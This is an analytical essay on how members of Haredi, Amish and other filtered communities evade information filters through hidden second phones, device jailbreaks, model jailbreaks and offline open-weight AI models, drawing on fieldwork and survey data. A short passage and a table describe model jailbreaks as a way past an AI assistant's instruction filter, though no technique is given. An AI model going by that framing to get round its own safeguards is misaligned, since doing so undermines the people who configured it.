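# Getting around community information filters with second devices, jailbreaks and AI models run at home

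## What community filters do and what it would mean for one to leak

A community information filter is any mix of rules, software, devices and sanctions that a community uses to limit what its members can see or ask. The best-documented examples are religious. In Israel, rabbinical authorities of the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) public certify "kosher" phones that have no internet access. In the United States, a mobile carrier for Christians began blocking pornography for all its subscribers in May 2026. Such filters are meant mainly for young people, some of whom get past them by using a hidden second phone or removing the restrictions on the phone they have. A newer possibility is to run an AI model on a laptop with no internet connection.

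People disagree about whether AI will make these filters tighter or looser. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects them to tighten. In a 2025 essay, *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*, he argues that a community using AI to filter, teach and monitor could shut out the wider world so thoroughly that "there won't be cracks". The opposing view is that filters will loosen because anyone can download an AI model for free and keep it on a private device. If a teenager can ask such a model anything unobserved, their environment is not fully closed, and perhaps nobody can keep them in it.

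### The argument that the cracks will close

Shlegeris begins by setting aside outcomes that would make his question moot. He assumes that AI systems do not seize power, that power among humans stays spread out roughly as it is now, and that society shares the wealth AI produces so that people can live without working. He also assumes that governments reach a rough compromise on closed information environments, neither forcing every AI to expose its users to diverse views nor allowing complete freedom to build sealed bubbles, much as American law today tolerates homeschooling.

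1. The outside world becomes more dangerous to enter. AI-made media hold attention better than anything people make now, and cultural shifts come faster because AI systems can try out provocative positions at speed. Manipulation also gets cheap. Skilled people already study the very rich to extract money from them, and once AI labour costs little, everyone is worth that effort. Parents who fear unfiltered exposure will therefore be right to fear it.
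2. Isolation takes less work. Sheltering a child today means vetting books and websites, hunting for curricula and finding like-minded families. An AI could write thousands of engaging novels that fit the family's values, teach university-level calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message the child sends.
3. Isolation costs less. Children from insular communities often lack the credentials and contacts that mainstream employers want. If nobody needs a job, and an AI can handle any dealings with outsiders, that price mostly disappears.
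4. Generations may stop replacing one another. Shlegeris adds biological immortality to the picture, which would leave the elders who set the rules in 2025 still in charge a thousand years later.
5. People will choose this. Faced with a conflict between a belief central to their identity and the principle of believing what a better-informed self would believe, most will keep the belief. A devout Christian whose AI finds the faith unfounded will switch to an AI that approves of it.

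This scenario has no data to support it, and Shlegeris says he is not confident in it. He also grants that the tools churches and parents use now work only in part. In his account, step 2 closes the gaps, more through monitoring than blocking. An AI reads every message, watches every interaction and intervenes at the right moment. A private copy of an AI model would undermine the scenario only if the monitoring missed it.

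One reader of the essay argued that if AI systems stay well-behaved and power stays dispersed, most people will sooner or later talk to an honest chatbot, out of curiosity or by accident, and it will be good at keeping the conversation going until they have thought things through. Shlegeris replied that parents could quite reasonably have their own AI watch over any conversation a child has with another one. The reader had already admitted that his argument depended on how well a community can keep a member from ever reaching an outside chatbot. Freely downloadable models make that harder, because a member can use one without a willing seller or a connection that the community can cut.

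Some of Shlegeris's own assumptions support the view that filters would leak. If power is dispersed and wealth is shared, no council of elders controls every maker of phones and models, and an adult member could probably afford a spare device. An eleven-year-old would have a harder time getting around the filter, because the parents hold the money and can search the bedroom.

### Where a filter can sit

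When someone opens a web page on a phone, an application takes the request, the operating system passes it on, and a network finds the right address and carries the traffic to and from a server. A filter can act at any of these points. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), a document of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, distinguishes blocks in the network, in look-up services such as the one that turns site names into addresses, and at the "endpoints", the machines at either end. For community filters, it helps to group the look-up services with the network, split the user's endpoint into device and application, and add the AI model that composes an answer itself, a layer that hardly mattered in 2016.

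Radiant Mobile, the Christian carrier, rents capacity on T-Mobile's network and filters at the network level. According to The Washington Times (2026), even an adult account holder cannot lift its block on pornography. Android Authority's *A new carrier is waging war on porn, Satanism, and... tattoos?* (2026) notes that subscribers can adjust some of its other blocks. The filter acts before a page loads, and the phone has no filtering app for the user to delete. But Barnes and colleagues point out that a block inside an access network affects only the people connected to it, so a phone on a neighbour's Wi-Fi is outside the carrier's filter. On an encrypted connection, a network filter can work from the server's address but cannot read the particular page unless someone has first configured the device to trust the filter as a go-between. A thorough network filter therefore needs some control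 over the device.

Kosher phones filter at the device. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a February 2022 analysis from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), reports that the basic models lack text messages, video, radio, a camera and internet access. Their numbers also begin with distinctive digits, so anyone who has a person's number can tell what kind of phone it belongs to. The digits don't block anything themselves, but they let other people enforce the restrictions, so a purely technical description leaves out part of how a community filter works.

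An app can also filter content, or simply report what its user looks for. Rees Green, in *Mobile network aimed at Christians promises to protect children*, describes Covenant Eyes, an app that alerts a friend or relative when users search for a site they have chosen to block. She rates network blocking as the stronger protection. That is plausible for users who want to get around the filter, since people can usually delete an app they installed, but an alert to a friend may work just as well for users who want the help.

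A filter on an AI model can take two forms. An instruction filter gives a general model rules about what not to discuss but leaves its knowledge in place. A knowledge filter leaves material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Shlegeris's calculus tutor could work either way, and a pupil might not notice the difference until he tried to talk it into discussing a filtered topic.

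### Block lists and allow lists

Each of these layers can use either a block list, which permits everything not on it, or an allow list, which permits only what is on it. Radiant's filter is mainly a block list. The phones that Haredi authorities permit for earning a living come close to an allow list, since INSS describes them as limited to e-mail, WhatsApp and particular websites that rabbis have approved.

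Block lists need constant upkeep because forbidden material moves to new addresses and new material appears every day. Barnes and colleagues cite a study of blocks on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, which found no lasting effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. Those were ordinary internet users under no communal pressure, so the result may not carry over to a close-knit community. An allow list avoids the upkeep problem by blocking every site that nobody has reviewed, but users lose a great deal of harmless and useful material. Allow lists also have gaps. An approved site can start to carry unapproved content, and people can send whatever they like through an approved messaging service.

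The distinction between block lists and allow lists also applies to AI. An instruction filter usually works as a block list. The model may discuss anything except the topics in its rules, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee the questions. A model trained only on approved texts is closer to an allow list.

### Open-weight models, local models and two kinds of jailbreak

Most people who use a chatbot send their questions over the internet to a company's computers, where the model runs. The company can keep a record, refuse to answer or change the model at any time. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted so that calculating with them turns a question into a plausible answer. If the developer publishes that file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, copy and run it. A model running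 on a person's own device is called a local model, and it needs no internet connection once it has been downloaded.

Running an AI model at home no longer takes much expertise. *How to Run a Chatbot on Your Laptop (and Why You Should)* (2025) recommends it to non-technical readers, partly for privacy. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shares an interview in which he describes keeping a couple of open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. He likens them to "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". A local model can be wrong in ways its user can't check offline, and it contains nothing about events after its training. But people can share a copy on a USB stick like any other file, and the publisher cannot recall it. The size of such models, their running costs and the quality of their answers need to be measured.

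"Jailbreak" means two things in this field. A device jailbreak removes the restrictions built into a phone or computer so that it can run software its maker or filter would have blocked. A model jailbreak gets an AI model to answer requests it was set to refuse, typically through the wording of the conversation, without changing the device. It can reveal only what the model learned in training, so it threatens an instruction filter much more than a knowledge filter.

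The ways around a filter therefore avoid different layers, and each leaves something in place that could still stop it.

| Route | What it avoids | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Second device | Device and application filters on the approved phone; the network filter too, if the second device connects another way | Relatives, teachers or neighbours who find it |
| Device jailbreak | The device filter and any application that depends on it | A network filter, or someone who inspects the phone |
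| Model jailbreak | An instruction filter in the approved AI assistant | A knowledge filter, or a log that someone reads |
| Local model | Any filter in the approved assistant and, after the download, the network filter | Hardware that runs only approved software |

Engineers have long known about second devices and jailbreaks. Barnes and colleagues observed in 2016 that blocking at an endpoint is hard to impose on an unwilling user, who can disable the block or switch to a different endpoint. Running an AI model at home is a newer route, but it still requires a suitable device. A member whose only device is a kosher phone needs a second device before an open-weight model is any use, so a determined community would push back by controlling hardware.

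### Possible, used and consequential leaks

A leak is information that reaches a member against the filter's purpose, so not all internet use is a leak. INSS describes a dispute in which Israel's communications minister treated widespread Haredi internet use as a reason to loosen the kosher phone system. The rabbis answered that most users went online sparingly, to earn a living. By the rabbis' account, such use fits the filter's purpose.

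Suppose that a nineteen-year-old in a strictly filtered household has a borrowed laptop and a memory stick with an open-weight model on it. A leak is possible. If she never plugs the stick in, or uses the model only to improve her English, nothing the filter was meant to keep out has reached her. If she asks the model about the age of the Earth and reads the answer, the leak is used. It becomes consequential if the answer changes what she believes or how she lives. She might also find the answer unconvincing and stay as she was, or come away with her faith strengthened.

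These stages call for different evidence. An engineer can show that a leak is possible by finding one gap. Surveys, interviews and usage counts can show whether people use the gap, but all of them are difficult when the behaviour is secret. Consequences are harder still to establish, because people who go looking for forbidden material may already have begun to doubt. Barnes and colleagues note that some network operators filter knowing that users can get around the block, because they assume few will bother. They also expect that assumption to weaken as easier tools appear.

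Two claims follow from the opposing thought, and they need separate tests. The first is that sealed environments, in which the community chooses every source a member can reach, including AI, always leak. It is hard to deny that members could get around any filter now in use, though "always" also has to cover the AI monitoring that Shlegeris describes, which no community is known to have built. But even where every phone has a known gap, members might not use it, or using it might have little effect, and in either sense the claim could be false. The second claim is that open weights therefore guarantee exit. For this to be true, a local model would have to reach the members who need it, escape notice, and give answers good enough to act on. Exit would also have to depend mainly on information, and political theorists dispute how far a right to leave depends on being able to afford it.

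## What fieldwork and interviews show about young people who evade filters

Most of the evidence that people get around community filters comes from researchers who spent time with them or interviewed them afterwards. The most extensive work is on Haredi Jews in Israel and New York. Its subjects include a boy who watched television at a disabled great-aunt's home, a schoolgirl who kept slipping away to a public library, and a father of five who read heretical blogs in his kitchen at night. Many subjects carried on like this for years while outwardly observant, and some never left the community.

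### From the kosher phone to the smartphone ban

In the mid-2000s, the Haredi rabbis' commission on communications endorsed only mobile phones stripped down to little more than voice calls, according to The Forward's *Kosher Tech*. The plan depended on the phone companies. Before the new phones became widely available, a reader wrote to the Haredi paper Dei'ah veDibur that customers might have trouble cancelling their existing contracts, and that the top rabbis might have to act together to make the three big companies release them.

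The rabbis' ban on texting is harder to explain than their ban on the internet, because the Haredi community is devoted to texts. To explain it, Rosenberg, Blondheim and Katz (2019), in *It's the text, stupid!*, interviewed Haredi activists who campaign against mobile phones and analysed online discussions among community members. They concluded that improper content threatens the community's outer boundary, while texting threatens its leaders' ability to monitor members and control how information spreads among them. People in a crowded flat can overhear a phone call but not a text message. If leaders banned texting for this reason, two members who text each other defeat part of the filter's purpose, even when neither has any news from outside.

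The activists' accounts are good evidence of their own reasons. The online discussions are weaker evidence of how the wider community reacted to the ban, since everyone posting in them had already got online, with or without permission. The same caution applies to *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (2025), which studied 1,905 Haredi forum posts about a government reform of the kosher phone system.

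The smartphone reopened a question that the kosher phone had largely settled. Rosenberg and Blondheim (2021), in *The smartphone and its punishment*, describe a campaign of some twenty years that grew harsher as more members acquired phones. They read the rabbis' decrees against smartphone users closely, in light of Jewish law and its history, and found a general strategy of social distancing, or cutting offenders off from other people. This kind of reading can show what rabbis threatened and how they justified it, but not how often anyone carried out the threats.

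Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studied ultra-Orthodox communities in New York, told Fordham University that schools there ask parents to sign a contract promising no smartphone and no internet at home, and can turn away the children of those who refuse. In Jerusalem the pressure has also been physical. After Israel's communications minister loosened the kosher phone system in 2022, Firstpost's *The controversy over kosher phones in Israel* reported attacks on several shops selling smartphones near the Haredi neighbourhood of Mea She'arim, and assaults on their customers.

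The New York campaign also kept widening its audience. In 2012 some forty thousand men filled a baseball stadium to hear rabbis warn against the internet. Many still didn't install filters, so the rabbis turned to women. *Ultra-Orthodox Jewish interiority, the Internet, and the crisis of faith* (Fader, 2017) describes a three-hour rally of fifteen thousand people in Brooklyn in 2014, which was compulsory for the high-school girls of one Hasidic group and their mothers. The campaign then turned to children, so a father with a forbidden phone had to worry about his own children as well as the rabbis. In an essay for The Immanent Frame, *Digital media, religious authority, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, Fader writes that boys and girls learned at school assemblies that a smartphone could corrupt them by touch or even by being nearby.

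One speaker at the 2014 rally gave a reason similar to the one behind the texting ban. He said God had arranged for a person with a forbidden thought to feel ashamed and alone, and to think he was the only crazy person in the world. On the internet, the speaker said, that person finds others who think the same way and starts to feel normal.

### Second phones and double lives

People usually got around these rules with a second phone. Fader writes that many New York men refused to give up their smartphones, or bought a kosher phone and secretly kept the smartphone. In The Jerusalem Post's *Religious rights NGO blasts haredi rabbi for iPhone ruling*, an ultra-Orthodox rabbi said that many in his community carry two phones, a kosher one whose number they give to their children's school and a smartphone for themselves. According to the Iyun essay *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?*, the habit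 is so common that every Haredi knows the joke about reaching into the wrong pocket.

A second phone is therefore poor evidence of religious doubt. One Haredi woman, a 38-year-old mother of eight who says she accepts the rabbis' decisions in most cases, told Religion News Service that many women keep two phones. She was concerned about domestic violence, and women were complaining at the time that kosher phones cut them off from abuse hotlines. Many other owners presumably want a smartphone for work or to watch films, and hide it from the school but have few religious doubts to confide to a friend.

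For some, though, the phone is part of a larger secret. In *Hidden Heretics*, Fader (2020) follows people who lead what they call double lives. They no longer believe that God gave the commandments, and they break them in private but keep them in public and in front of their families. She did her fieldwork between 2013 and 2019, joining her subjects in Facebook and WhatsApp groups and at bars, parties and family weddings. She told The Times of Israel that she had spoken to 20 men and 20 women living this way, and to more than 100 people in all, including therapists and rabbis. To protect her subjects, she made several of her characters composites, so the book is better evidence of how such lives tend to go than of what happened to any one person.

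She opens with Yisroel, a Hasidic man from Brooklyn. He noticed contradictions in religious texts at thirteen, asked a teacher about them once, and learned from the angry answer to keep quiet. In 2003, when he was twenty-nine and working with computers, he began secretly searching for articles on biblical criticism and science. Later he argued with doubters on forums under a false name, at first hoping to prove them wrong. He broke a commandment for the first time in 2012, when he switched on a musical mobile on the Sabbath to calm his crying baby.

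His secret came out in 2014 through his behaviour rather than a device. His wife noticed that he had stopped washing his hands in the ritual manner on waking, and when she asked, he told her everything. A few months later, a self-appointed Committee on Modesty contacted him through his brother-in-law. Its members had somehow learned that he had bought his twelve-year-old daughter a science book with a section on evolution. They wanted him to sign a promise to stop using social media. They also threatened to have his children expelled from school and to inform his parents unless he and his wife saw a religious therapist, who would report back to the committee.

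By then, Yisroel had been reading forbidden material for eleven years. A filter that searched his computer might have caught him sooner, but the people around him were watching his habits, which software tricks can't hide.

Others faced harsher consequences. Two of Fader's interviewees lost their places in their communities during her research. In another case, people encouraged a man's wife to divorce him, and he no longer has any contact with his children. Yet Fader was surprised by how much communities tolerated. People who didn't break the rules openly could usually stay until their children began to question or misbehave. Yisroel's case fits this pattern, since the committee acted against him over a book for his daughter.

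Most of Fader's double-lifers are married adults, so her work is only indirect evidence about teenagers. *Hidden Heretics* shows that the women among them had less access to devices than the men and less freedom to go out and meet others. A teenager living at home would probably have less of both. Teenagers appear in her research mostly as double-lifers' children, and some supported the filters their parents were evading. Fader told Yzza Sedrati (2022), in *Ayala Fader on her book, Hidden Heretics*, that competing values were hard on teenagers, who sometimes felt they had to protect themselves from their own parents' influence.

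Fader also found that the internet had started very few of these doubts. Almost all her interviewees had made their life-changing discoveries in library books. Going online gave them company, and every one of them told her it made them feel they weren't crazy. The speaker at the rally had feared this, but the company often made staying easier.

### Borrowed screens, libraries and internet shops

People who have left the community talk more directly about their teens. For *Utilizing information communication technologies (ICTs) during the process of disaffiliating*, David and Shomron (2025) interviewed 14 women and 9 men who had grown up Haredi in Israel, recruited partly through other interviewees (snowball sampling). Both researchers, one of them a former Haredi, took part in each interview, which usually lasted about 90 minutes. They grouped the accounts under three themes: a "sneak peek"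 at the outside world, mixed attraction to and suspicion of digital media, and a lack of digital skills.

All 23 had used forbidden media before leaving, in secret and in fear. They expected to be expelled from school, lose their chance of a good marriage, or be shunned if they were caught. They got access in three ways.

Some young people used devices belonging to people nearby who had permission or didn't keep the rules. The great-aunt with the television had hers because of her disability. Others improvised, like the students at one yeshiva, a religious college, who shared a battered radio until the head of the school found it and broke it. One man got a phone without his family's knowledge because a friend registered the line in the friend's name. Others went to libraries and shops. A girl at a seminary in Bnei Brak, a Haredi city, spent hours in a public library fifteen minutes' walk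 away, and a seventeen- or eighteen-year-old first saw the internet in a Jerusalem shop that charged a few shekels an hour. A boy came into a hardware dealer's shop every day to watch the television, and when the dealer noticed, he told the boy to take a chair.

Only a few of the 23 people in David and Shomron's study had a forbidden device of their own, such as a small radio or an MP3 player, while they lived as Haredim. People often left with only a kosher phone. Most of these young people therefore had nothing that could have run a local AI model. This finding may be dated, because fifteen of the 23 were in their thirties, so many of them grew up before smartphones were cheap. David and Shomron expect smaller and more affordable devices to spread in such communities.

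The second theme explains some of the hesitation. Before they left, some interviewees had themselves opposed digital media as a danger to a devout life. Books and radio seemed more acceptable to them than television or the internet. Warnings could also backfire. Chaya, an artist in her twenties, had read so often that the internet was dangerous that she wanted to see it for herself. When she finally reached Google, she looked for a video about a woman she knew who had left.

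The third theme is how well people could judge the information they found. They had grown up trusting whatever was in writing, especially if the writer had a title such as "Dr". After leaving, many suddenly became distrustful, sometimes because a scam or a hacker had caught them out. Chava, a divorced mother who works in banking, first denied that Covid existed and later decided that it was real but exaggerated. She still had no method for checking what she read. Information that gets past a filter can thus reach people who have no practice in judging it. Those who still trust whatever is in writing would presumably also believe a fluent chatbot when it is wrong.

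### Secret access as a release

Many of David and Shomron's interviewees used media secretly for years, and this helped them remain Haredi because they could briefly experience life outside the community without leaving it. They said it released frustration and steadied their moods. Sarah, now a social worker, was badly depressed as a young Hasidic woman and found some relief in a forum about depression and in fan forums for two Israeli singers. Another woman remembered chat rooms as a place where she could write what she liked without being slapped for it.

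The relief faded as the films, books and forums raised people's expectations of life and made the gap between those expectations and their own lives harder to bear. Michal, a teacher, recalled daydreaming during her community's lessons for brides about sex as she knew it from novels. Her marriage was nothing like the novels. David and Shomron conclude that outside media can help people stay or move them to leave, and can do both to the same person at different stages.

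Fader said that some people left because they couldn't go on living a double life, not because they lacked a smartphone. If she is right, a community that hunts harder for hidden phones may drive out some members who would have stayed if their phone use had been quietly overlooked. It may also stop others from using phones before their expectations change. Interviews can show that both happen, but not which happens more.

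David and Shomron interviewed only people who had left, which makes the release effect especially hard to judge. Anyone whom secret radio or a hidden phone satisfied for life couldn't appear in the study, so the effect may well be stronger than the interviews suggest. Snowball sampling adds to the problem, since people tend to recommend friends with similar histories. Fader's book helps correct for this because her double-lifers stayed, but she sought out people in a crisis of belief. Members who watch films on a second phone, believe what the rabbis teach and never think of leaving appear mainly in jokes and in passing remarks to reporters. No one knows how many people lead double lives, and guesses run from a hundred to tens of thousands.

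Relying on memory is a further difficulty. Most of the 23 couldn't name a moment when they left, and many described a process lasting months or years. A woman who has since built a secular life may remember the library as her first step out, while a classmate who also went there but stayed in the community might remember it as a quiet place to read. Finding out how much difference the library itself made would require repeated interviews, over several years, with people still inside. *Ex-ultra-Orthodox use of social media to cope with their new path*, Ben-Gurion University's summary of related research by David and colleagues, reports that most leavers start using social media only after they have gone, which is another reason for caution.

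### Amish teenagers before baptism

The Amish, a Christian people of North America who restrict many modern technologies, treat some evasion by young people differently. Their churches baptise only those old enough to choose it, commonly in their late teens or early twenties, and church discipline binds only baptised members. An unbaptised eighteen-year-old with a smartphone may be disobeying his parents without breaking any vow to the church. Many parents tolerate behaviour in these years that the church would punish in a member, and expect it to end at baptism.

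Fader found nearly the reverse in the Haredi communities she studied, which could overlook a discreet adult but acted when children were at risk. The Amish give young people the most freedom and become strict once a person has joined the church. A teenager's phone is therefore a much weaker sign of rebellion among the Amish, and giving it up is part of the decision about baptism that everyone expects the teenager to face. The rule itself doesn't show whether those years with a phone make baptism less likely. Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar's *Negotiating agency* (2017), which David and Shomron cite, compares the two communities directly, but it covers women's responses to the internet, not teenagers'.

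### When the outsider is an AI

In these studies, people learned about the outside world through radios, books, search engines and strangers on forums. By 2026, some Haredim had begun to ask an AI instead. For *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (2026), a report for the Israeli outlet Shomrim, Lir Spiriton spoke to a 32-year-old man from one of the largest Haredi communities. Several of his friends had dropped their stricter filters because the filters made AI tools useless for their work. This also left their computers more open to other content.

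Leaders have responded by banning conversation with AI while allowing some use of it as a tool. According to Spiriton, the rabbis of the Ger Hasidic movement forbade followers to hold any dialogue with an AI model on their phones, and ruled out software that allows free conversation even for earning a living. They permitted limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical work without open-ended exchanges. Their predecessors drew much the same line when they objected to texting. Voice-only phones block a great deal, but they weren't designed to block an AI that can talk. After someone published telephone numbers that let callers put questions to an AI from any phone, including one without internet access, rabbis in the United States held an emergency meeting and decreed a day of fasting and prayer.

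Malki, a 21-year-old who spoke to Spiriton, grew up in a very insular Hasidic community and left it about a year before the report appeared in April 2026. She was already thinking of leaving when she first tried to learn about the outside world, and it frightened her. She had grown up believing that everything out there was monstrous, including the organisations that help people leave, and she didn't dare contact these groups until a year after she left. While still in the community, she wrote her thoughts for herself. Then her parents tried to marry her off quickly, and at about that time she started using AI.

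She had been on the internet before, but said "it wasn't the same thing". She began with everyday questions and slowly moved on to asking what growing up in a large family does to people psychologically, what tragedy is, what kinds of love there are, how to tell her parents that she was leaving, and whether she was allowed to be angry with them. She said she felt less alone and felt that someone understood her.

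Fader's double-lifers got that kind of reassurance from other people, who might have exposed them. Malki got it without trusting anyone she knew, though a company or a filter could perhaps have read what she typed. Her memories are also fresher than those of most of David and Shomron's interviewees. But she is one person in an article about how AI is changing Haredi life, and she was considering leaving before she used it. AI may have sped up her departure or made it less frightening, or she may have just used it for company while doing what she would have done anyway. Most of the questions she recalls need no up-to-date information, so a local model could have answered them offline, though perhaps not well.

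## How many people evade filters: surveys and usage counts

Malki's story can't show how many others are like her. Surveys put some bounds on the number, but pollsters mostly ask who goes online, and that includes people who follow the rules, such as a Haredi bookkeeper who reads her e-mail over a filtered connection. Figures on unfiltered connections, smartphones and social media are more useful, but people also have the most reason to hide using these.

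### Haredi internet use, filtered and unfiltered

David and Shomron cite a representative survey in which 47.4% of Haredim had internet access at home and 12.6% used social media. Among all Israelis, including Haredim, the figures were 90% and 83%. In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) analysed more recent data, for 2024, from the Social Survey of Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics (CBS).

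| 2024, from Regev and Miletzky | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 68% | 93% |
| Use it daily or almost daily | 44% | 86% |
| Family has a home connection | 53% | 94% |
| Family owns a computer | 64% | 90% |
| Use WhatsApp | 39% | 91% |
| Use social networks or discussion groups | 14% | 75% |

The 14% figure for social network use is uncertain because Regev and Miletzky describe it once as a share of all Haredim and once as a share of Haredi internet users. If the second description is correct, fewer than 10% of all Haredim use social networks.

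In the Israel Democracy Institute's (IDI) *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) give almost the same figure for internet use, 69%, but they used the same CBS survey, so this is not an independent check. Their longer series, in IDI's Hebrew yearbook for 2025, shows Haredi use at 28% in 2008–09, about 43% from 2012 to 2017, 54% in 2018–19 and 66% in 2020–21, with little change since. The pandemic pushed work and public services online, which explains part of that rise, but the rise had begun earlier.

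The CBS survey is a limited measure of evasion by young people. The IDI series covers only people aged 20 and over, and since 2023 the question on internet use has excluded browsing on a smartphone. A yeshiva student whose only way online is a hidden phone would therefore count as a non-user even if he answered honestly.

The best official figure for smartphones is older. INSS reports that 70% of Haredim in the 2020 CBS survey had no phone with internet access. The share using mobile internet had doubled from 15% to 30% after two leading rabbis ruled in 2014 that people could use filtered phones to earn a living, so much of that growth may have come from people following the ruling. INSS concludes that only the 15% on social networks were ignoring the rabbis. That seems too low, since a person can watch films or read forbidden blogs without joining a social network.

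Only a few surveys separate filtered from unfiltered access. INSS cites a 2021 estimate by Askaria, a research company that studies the Haredi public, that 78% of Haredi home connections had a filter. In the Israel Internet Association's newest survey, 85% of home connections had a filter and 59% of smartphones had a permanent one, according to *Survey: 60% of Haredim Are on the Internet*, an article on the Israeli news site Srugim. The 60% in the headline, up from 50% in 2022, probably refers to home connections.

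Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how many people have unfiltered access. If 53% to 60% of Haredi households have an internet connection and 15% of those connections lack a filter, then 8% or 9% of households have unfiltered internet at home. The same calculation for 2021 gives about 10%, so home internet has spread without any clear growth in unfiltered homes. If 30% of adults still have a smartphone and 41% of those phones lack a permanent filter, then about one adult in eight has a smartphone without a permanent filter. The smartphone estimate combines figures from different years and pollsters, and it leaves out phones that their owners didn't report.

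Most people with filters seem content with them. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) describes a telephone survey of 795 Haredim, in which the vast majority of those with a filtered connection did not want any blocked service opened. About 80% of the sample used the internet, well above the CBS figure, but this included use on workplace computers, in pay-by-the-hour internet rooms and at synagogue terminals. Over 80% feared becoming addicted, and 76% feared for their children's education in values. Only 34% were concerned about marriage prospects and school places, the sanctions that feature prominently in accounts by people who left.

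Younger adults also seem to have less access than older ones. Srugim reports that the young are more conservative about owning smartphones. Regev and Miletzky found a home connection in 49% of families in their twenties, compared with 57% of those in their forties and fifties. They attribute the difference to work, which brings people online as their careers develop. Young parents also still have to get their children into schools, which gives them more reason to go without a connection or to deny having one.

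The table shows that 64% of families own a computer and 53% have a home connection, so at least 11% have a computer but no internet at home. A network filter has nothing to filter in those homes. These percentages don't show whether the families' computers could run a local model.

### AI use

No one seems to have published a figure for how many Haredim use AI. Two people gave Spiriton accounts based on the people they know. A man from a large Haredi community said that "everyone" there consults ChatGPT, most of them through a filter, and a rabbi who opposes AI said its use was already widespread.

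National figures are a poor substitute. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by the Israel Internet Association, which found that 88% of the Israeli public uses ChatGPT and 99% uses WhatsApp. Cahaner and Malach's population figures show that Haredim make up about 9% of Israelis aged 20 and over, and the CBS found that 61% of them don't use WhatsApp. Even if every other adult used it, the national figure couldn't exceed about 95%. So either the pollsters reached few offline Haredim, or many Haredim conceal their WhatsApp use from government interviewers. The first is more likely, because the CBS also finds non-users among other Israelis. The 88% for ChatGPT probably describes Israelis who are already online.

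### How many leave

David and Shomron write that, by most estimates, between 6% and 10% of people born into the Haredi community leave "each year". This can't be right, because only 29% of any group would remain after twenty years at 6% a year, and only 12% at 10%. Cahaner and Malach also put the growth of the Haredi population at about 4.2% a year. To grow that fast while losing 6% annually, the community would need births equal to more than 10% of its population every year, far above any known birth rate.

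The 6% appears to come from the Pew Research Center's *Israel's Religiously Divided Society* (2016), which found that 94% of Israeli adults raised as Haredim still described themselves as Haredi. It is therefore the share who had left by the time they were interviewed, whatever their age. David and Shomron take the 10% from a 2021 study by Gordon and Regev, and it makes sense only as the same kind of share.

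About 85% or more of young Amish people join the church, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which publishes the standard population estimates. This rate measures something different from the Haredi retention rate, because an Amish teenager has to choose baptism, while a person raised Haredi counts as retained unless he tells a pollster he is no longer Haredi. Someone living a double life might well say he still is.

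Both rates show that communities can keep most of their young people despite leaks in their filters, and the Amish do so even though many parents tolerate phones before baptism. But many of the adults counted in these rates grew up before smartphones, and nearly all grew up before chatbots. A change in the behaviour of today's sixteen-year-olds would take years to affect a retention rate.

### Household filters and what adolescents still saw

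Surveys of families can test more directly whether filters keep material out. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash (2018) compared young people in homes with and without filters. They first analysed existing European data on roughly 18,700 young people, then ran a study of about 1,000 British adolescents and their caregivers, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Caregivers reported whether they used a filter, and adolescents reported what they had recently seen online.

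The link between filters and exposure was inconsistent and too small to matter much in practice. Przybylski and Nash calculated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to prevent one young person from encountering sexual material. The number of households is one divided by the reduction in risk, so 17 corresponds to a reduction of about six percentage points and 77 to just over one.

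The comparison could make filters look less effective than they are, because some parents may install one after their child has already seen material they want blocked. Adolescents also see things on friends' phones, which no home filter covers. In a Haredi neighbourhood, those phones are more likely to be filtered or kosher, so the same software might work better there. The study is good evidence against relying on a home filter alone, but weaker evidence about filters that a whole community enforces.

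### National age limits in Australia and Britain

Two national rules have since produced much larger counts. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure counts enforcement actions, and one teenager can have several accounts. It doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age or borrowed a parent's.

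In Britain, sites carrying pornography and some other harmful material had to introduce strong age checks by 25 July 2025. Many people responded by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another server and can make the user appear to be in a different country. The regulator Ofcom reported in *Online Nation 2025* that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. These totals show that many people can take up a workaround within weeks and that many of them soon stop. They don't separate children from adults, many of whom may have disliked proving their age to a pornography site.

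Neither case predicts how many people would evade a community filter. Australia penalises companies, not children or their parents. Some parents take the child's side, and before the law changed many children under 13 had set up accounts with a parent's help. A Haredi girl with a secret account risks her school place and her siblings' marriages, and the people enforcing the rule live in her home. She also has less to gain from joining a social network if few of her friends are on it. Both differences should make evasion rarer than in Sydney or London. But she may be willing to risk more than a teenager in those cities, who usually wants what her classmates have, because she may be looking for something nobody around her will discuss.

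### Counting what people have reason to deny

Some surveys suggest far more forbidden use than official figures do. The Algemeiner's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* (2021) describes an IDI report in which half of Haredi internet users were on social networks. Since about two thirds of Haredim were online, that is roughly a third of all Haredim, compared with the 15% that the CBS found in 2020. The pollsters may have defined social networks differently or reached a more connected sample, and respondents may have trusted one interviewer more than another.

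Concealment would lower all these estimates. Respondents may suspect that a pollster who phones to ask about the internet is calling for a school, and relatives may be listening. According to Regev and Miletzky, many Haredi schools require parents to declare that they have no computer at home, yet 64% of families own one. Presumably, some of those families chose laxer schools and others signed a false declaration. Parents who signed falsely have a strong reason to tell a pollster what they told the school.

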